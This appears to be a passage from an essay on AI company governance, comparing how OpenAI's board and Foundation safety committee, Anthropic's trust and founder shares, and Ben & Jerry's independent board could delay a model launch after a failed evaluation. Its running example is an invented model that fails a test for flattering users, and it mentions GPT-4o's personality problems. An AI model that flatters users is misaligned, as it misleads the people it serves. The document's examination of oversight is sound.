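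Paying the officer a bonus for successful launches would give her the same bias as the training team. The Federal Reserve sensibly requires a chief risk officer's pay to be consistent with objective assessment, but this rule avoids one bias without giving the officer a reason to care about delay.

A limited power to delay a launch seems better than a full veto. The officer would have the last word on the test results and could also hold back a failed model for, say, two weeks. She would have to give written reasons, and the board could end or extend the hold. Only the board could dismiss her, and it would review her past holds each year, including those that turned out to be unnecessary. This would make her accountable for her judgement to the board rather than to the person whose launch she had delayed.

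In the invented company, the head of evaluation would impose the hold on Wednesday. To launch on Friday, the chief executive would have to persuade the directors that the delay was a mistake, because dismissing the head of evaluation or reversing her finding would not lift the hold.

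## Boards, trusts and foundations above the chief executive

A hold on a failed model lasts only as long as the directors support it. In an ordinary company they can legally insist on it, because they can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in November 2023, but he returned to the job five days later.

### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Investors in the subsidiary did not elect the nonprofit's directors, who had no duty to increase profits. The board had six members, including Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. On Friday 17 November the other four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

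Brockman resigned that day. Investors pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and by Monday Microsoft, the largest of them, had offered jobs to both men and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board and Adam D'Angelo stayed.

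The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for the new board and concluded in March 2024 that the old one had acted within its broad discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The directors had formal authority over the post of chief executive, but in practice their authority depended on the staff, who could make the company nearly worthless by leaving. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that those employees held valuable equity and that the dismissal seemed likely to wreck a valuation of more than $80 billion. Loyalty and money both gave them reason to support Altman, so it is impossible to tell from their letter which mattered more.

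The directors also weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they moved quickly, without a full inquiry and without warning the people whose support they would need. Staff might have been divided if they had seen a documented case against Altman, but a warning would have given him time to organise.

OpenAI's board also knew little about what the company was doing. Toner said in 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors who learn of a launch after it happens cannot stop it, and nearly the only thing they can still do is dismiss the chief executive. WilmerHale traced the dispute to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, so the episode doesn't show whether a board would lose a dispute over a dangerous model. It does suggest that a board needs powers short of dismissal.

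### The OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns). The Foundation then held about 26 per cent of the Group. It appoints and can remove the Group's directors.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair at the time of the reorganisation, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sat on the Foundation's board but not the Group's, though he could attend the Group's board meetings and receive its safety information. On paper, the committee can therefore learn about a model from the company itself and stop it within days, without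 dismissing anyone.

These powers rest partly on undertakings that OpenAI gave to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose the reorganisation. It agreed to keep the Foundation in control and the committee in place, and to give notice of major changes in governance. An attorney general could take a breach to court, so the committee is harder to abolish quietly than a company policy. However, attorneys general have many other duties and depend largely on OpenAI for information.

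The weak point is the overlap between the two boards. At the start, they had the same members apart from Kolter, and Altman belonged to both. If the Group's directors approved a reckless launch, nearly the same people, acting as the Foundation's board, would have to decide whether to remove themselves. The Foundation's board could presumably also overrule or replace its own committee. And because the Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in the Group, halting a release could cost it a great deal of money.

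Supporters of the arrangement can fairly answer that the Foundation's directors don't personally receive that money, and that a charity with a large stake can afford its own experts and lawyers. A fully separate board would be more independent but less well informed, since directors who sit on both boards attend the Group's meetings and know far more about its models than the board of 2023 did.

The committee is not publicly known to have halted a release. OpenAI paused training in August and September 2026 and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and it announced these as company decisions. The committee may have demanded them, approved them or only been told about them, and managers may have acted because they expected it to object.

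### Anthropic's trust and its founders

After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Anthropic's investors and customers spent the weekend asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. A spokesperson explained in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that this was because the Long-Term Benefit Trust could only elect directors and "could not remove the CEO or President" or any other employee.

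Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company's success and are supposed to give its directors a reason to balance the public's interests against the stockholders'. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) sets out the supporters' case. It treats the trust as an addition to the public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to pursue a public purpose. The trust influences who becomes a director, while investors still deal with a fairly normal board. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic as it designed the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she still thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic.

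The company added another body when it sold shares to the public. It filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version on 2 November. It priced the shares at $83 on 18 November and expected the sale to close on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on 19 November. The table follows the original prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Class of share | Who holds it | What it votes on |
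|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing the directors who make up a majority of the board |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of the other directors |
| A | Public investors, among others | General matters, with one vote per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
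| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

The trust and Founder LLC each hold a single share, and neither share pays anything. Public investors can't outvote the founders however many shares they buy.

Dario Amodei shares control of the founders' vote with the other six founders. Each of the seven has one vote inside Founder LLC, so Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* calculates that any four can decide. Without a majority, the founders' votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The founders lose this voting share once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. This makes Anthropic's chief executive less powerful than Zuckerberg, who needs nobody else's vote at Meta. But one of the other six founders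 is Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, and another is Jared Kaplan, who has approved releases as Responsible Scaling Officer. A founder who opposed Amodei on a launch would be voting against a close colleague and, in most cases, a boss.

Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Investors who want quick returns cannot vote them out for delaying a model. The same article reports investors' worry that founders who can ignore shareholders sometimes do so at great cost. At Meta, outside investors wanted more caution than the founder did. The company resisted shareholders' proposals on child safety for years and agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to settle the issue.

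Investors can put pressure on a board even when they have no vote. Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 but still helped to reverse its decision to dismiss Sam Altman. Amazon has accepted a 12 per cent cap on its stake in Anthropic, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026). But Anthropic also depends on suppliers of computing power, and its commitments to purchases and leases total about $895 billion, with almost $70 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Directors who vote to delay a model have to consider those bills, no matter who elected them.

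### How much of the board the trust controls

The trust may not fully control all four of its seats on the board, although the evidence for this is weak. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, an aggregator's rewrite of a news story, reports that the trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a seventh. The board's nominating committee must consent before that seventh director can take or lose the seat, and the founders are likely to control the committee. The prospectus leaves room for such an exception, since its cover describes the trust as only "generally" having the authority to elect and remove the majority. If the aggregator is right, the trust alone controls three of the seven seats, and it needs the agreement of people it is supposed to check to fill the deciding one.

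Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require its members to be independent, but they exempt a company that someone else controls. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) explains that Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power over the board. That power was meant to restrain the company's leaders, but it also allowed one of them to help choose directors.

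The safety and risk committee looks more independent. When Anthropic filed, the committee's members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, both of whom the trust had elected.

The trustees have expertise, but little of it is in AI. In October they were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs that month. Anthropic (2026) had announced another trustee in January, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, but he was no longer on Lichtenberg's list. Trustees this new would depend heavily on others to explain an evaluation report.

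### Who can overrule or end the trust

Anthropic admitted from the start that the trust was an experiment. It explained in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, and that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power. It did not publish the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, written before the share offering, argued that outsiders therefore could not know whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. It also pointed out that the agreement's enforcers are the company and groups of long-standing stockholders. OpenAI's undertakings can at least be enforced by people who work for neither the company nor its investors.

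Some accounts before the offering put the required majority at 85 per cent of shareholder votes. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post of 7 October (loops, 2026), found no clause in the charter then in force that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one needed the trustees' consent. Any rule for ending the trust over their objections would therefore have to be in the unpublished agreement.

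The founders' share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes. If an 85 per cent rule survived the offering and counted every general vote, the founders could now block any attempt to abolish the trust. To abolish it themselves, they would need 34.9 of the remaining 49.9 percentage points, or about 70 per cent of the public's votes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as giving the founders an easier route, in which they and the employees together can overrule the trust. This would explain the employees' special shares, which carry votes only on limited matters. The cover of the prospectus does not list those matters, so it neither confirms nor contradicts his reading.

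If Mowshowitz is right, the trust is well protected against outside investors but poorly protected against the people who run the company. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign before the board gave way. Anthropic's employees could instead vote with the founders. They also own shares whose price would probably drop if the trust's directors dismissed a popular chief executive.

A reasonable case for such a rule is that trustees choose their own successors, so without it a foolish or captured majority could keep itself in place forever. The founders could not use the rule by themselves, and many employees joined Anthropic because they worry about AI, so a founder who attacked the trust to launch something dangerous might lose the vote. That safeguard works only if employees hear the trustees' side, and the dismissals at OpenAI in October showed that staff are not always sure what they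 may discuss with outsiders.

The Standard reports that Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. But those provisions require directors to balance several interests, and directors can justify most decisions that way. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that Anthropic has warned investors it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor quoted by HeadTopics, expects the real test to come when doing so becomes costly.

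### The trustees object to Friday's launch

Suppose the invented company has Anthropic's structure and one of the trust's seats on the board is vacant, as one was at Anthropic in early October.

The trustees would first have to find out about Wednesday's failed test. Anthropic sends them its reports on catastrophic risk, and loops found that they also receive advance notice of a few major actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model. The test concerned flattery, which is in neither category, so somebody, perhaps a director or a worried evaluator, would have to tell them.

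Suppose a director does so on Wednesday night, and on Thursday morning the trustees agree that the launch should wait. They can tell the chief executive, but they cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over daily management and strategy. A launch date is a matter for management, so the chief executive could go ahead anyway.

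The trustees can next turn to the three directors they elected, but those directors don't have to vote as the trustees ask. They have to weigh the shareholders' returns and the interests of everyone the company affects, and one of them might honestly decide that a model's flattery is only a nuisance and doesn't justify losing several weeks' revenue. Even if all three agree with the trustees and get an emergency meeting on Thursday afternoon, the vote is tied three to three if the chief executive, the president and the remaining director vote to launch. Under Anthropic's charter before the offering, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the invented company has the same rule, its chief executive can break the tie and the model goes on sale on Friday.

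Filling the vacant seat would give the trustees a majority, but it would not happen by Friday. At Anthropic, Jay Kreps resigned as a director in May, and more than four months later the trust had not replaced him. If the aggregator's account of the seventh seat is accurate, a nominating committee that includes the president could also refuse its consent and preserve the tie.

By the following spring the trustees might have their fourth director. The board could then withdraw the model, or require the chief executive to get its approval before launching any model that has failed a test. If the chief executive defied it, the board could dismiss her. Like OpenAI's directors, it would then face the question of whether the staff would accept a successor. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees might also respond by overruling the trust.

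The trust can do very little about one launch, but it could do a good deal about a habit of ignoring evaluators, because a chief executive who expects to meet the same directors every month for years has a reason to avoid antagonizing them. Under OpenAI's structure, the trustees' objection would be much easier to act on. The Safety and Security Committee could halt the launch on Thursday if it regarded flattery as a safety matter. It would have a decent argument for doing so, since OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o update to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch.

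### Ben & Jerry's

Ben & Jerry's is a longer-running example of an independent board disagreeing with an owner. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed, unusually, that Ben & Jerry's would keep its own board. Unilever did not choose most of the board's members, and the board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, and it could appoint the chief executive after consulting the board.

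In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories. Unilever disliked the decision, which had provoked a political backlash and led several American states to sell their Unilever investments. In June 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to the local licensee, who could keep selling in the territories, instead of trying to reverse the vote of Ben & Jerry's board. The board sued, arguing that the sale broke the 2000 agreement. A federal judge refused to block the sale while the case was pending because the board had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, and the two sides settled that December.

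The Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever were back in court two years later. The board alleged that Unilever had stopped it from speaking publicly about Gaza, and later that Unilever was removing Ben & Jerry's chief executive, David Stever, for supporting the social mission. Unilever rejected the claims. In December 2025 Ben & Jerry's new parent, the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which Unilever had just spun off, introduced term limits that made the board's long-serving chair ineligible to continue. Magnum defended its changes as good governance, and term limits are common, but these also removed the owner's most persistent opponent.

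In the terms used for AI companies, Unilever bypassed the board in 2022, and Magnum's rule removed one of the board's members. The board had authority over a subject, but the owner controlled the money, the assets and the chief executive, and could use them to defeat the board's decisions on it. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, has authority over people, since it chooses directors, but hardly any over particular subjects.

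Unilever's side of the dispute deserves some sympathy, because the company had to bear the financial and political consequences of a decision it had not made, much as a chief executive would if evaluators could cancel a launch. Still, for two decades the independent board helped a subsidiary of a multinational take positions its owner disliked, and because the board's powers came from a contract, it could at least take its complaint to court. Anthropic's trustees would benefit in the same way if they had a right, which the founders could not take away, to enforce the trust agreement.

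*Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported an argument from Harvard Law School that compares Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and Anthropic and warns of a veto by investors. The article appeared in June 2026, months before the public learned of Founder LLC. Since the offering, the founders have had more formal power than Wall Street over the trust's future, so the people who run Anthropic may be the closer parallel to Unilever.

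### Whether these bodies reach the specification and training

All these bodies have more influence over who leads the company than over what its models learn. OpenAI's committee comes closest to influencing what models learn. If it can refuse a release until the company reduces a risk, it can in effect demand more training or a clearer rule in the Model Spec. But it would act only on safety or security, and only when a model was finished or nearly finished, so it might never review a change to the Model Spec's passage on political questions.

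Anthropic's trust has a say in releases that depend heavily on marginal risk analysis, but nothing published gives it a vote on the text of Claude's constitution or on what the training team rewards. Founder LLC has no such vote either, although several of its members help make these decisions in their day jobs.

A board can take any decision away from the chief executive. If the trust's directors had a working majority, they could pass a resolution that reserved changes to the constitution for the board, sent every failed evaluation straight to the safety and risk committee, and let that committee delay a launch. They could do this without a new trust, a new class of share or the founders' consent as shareholders. The directors would have to think the wording of a specification was worth an argument with the chief executive, and the trustees can choose directors who do.
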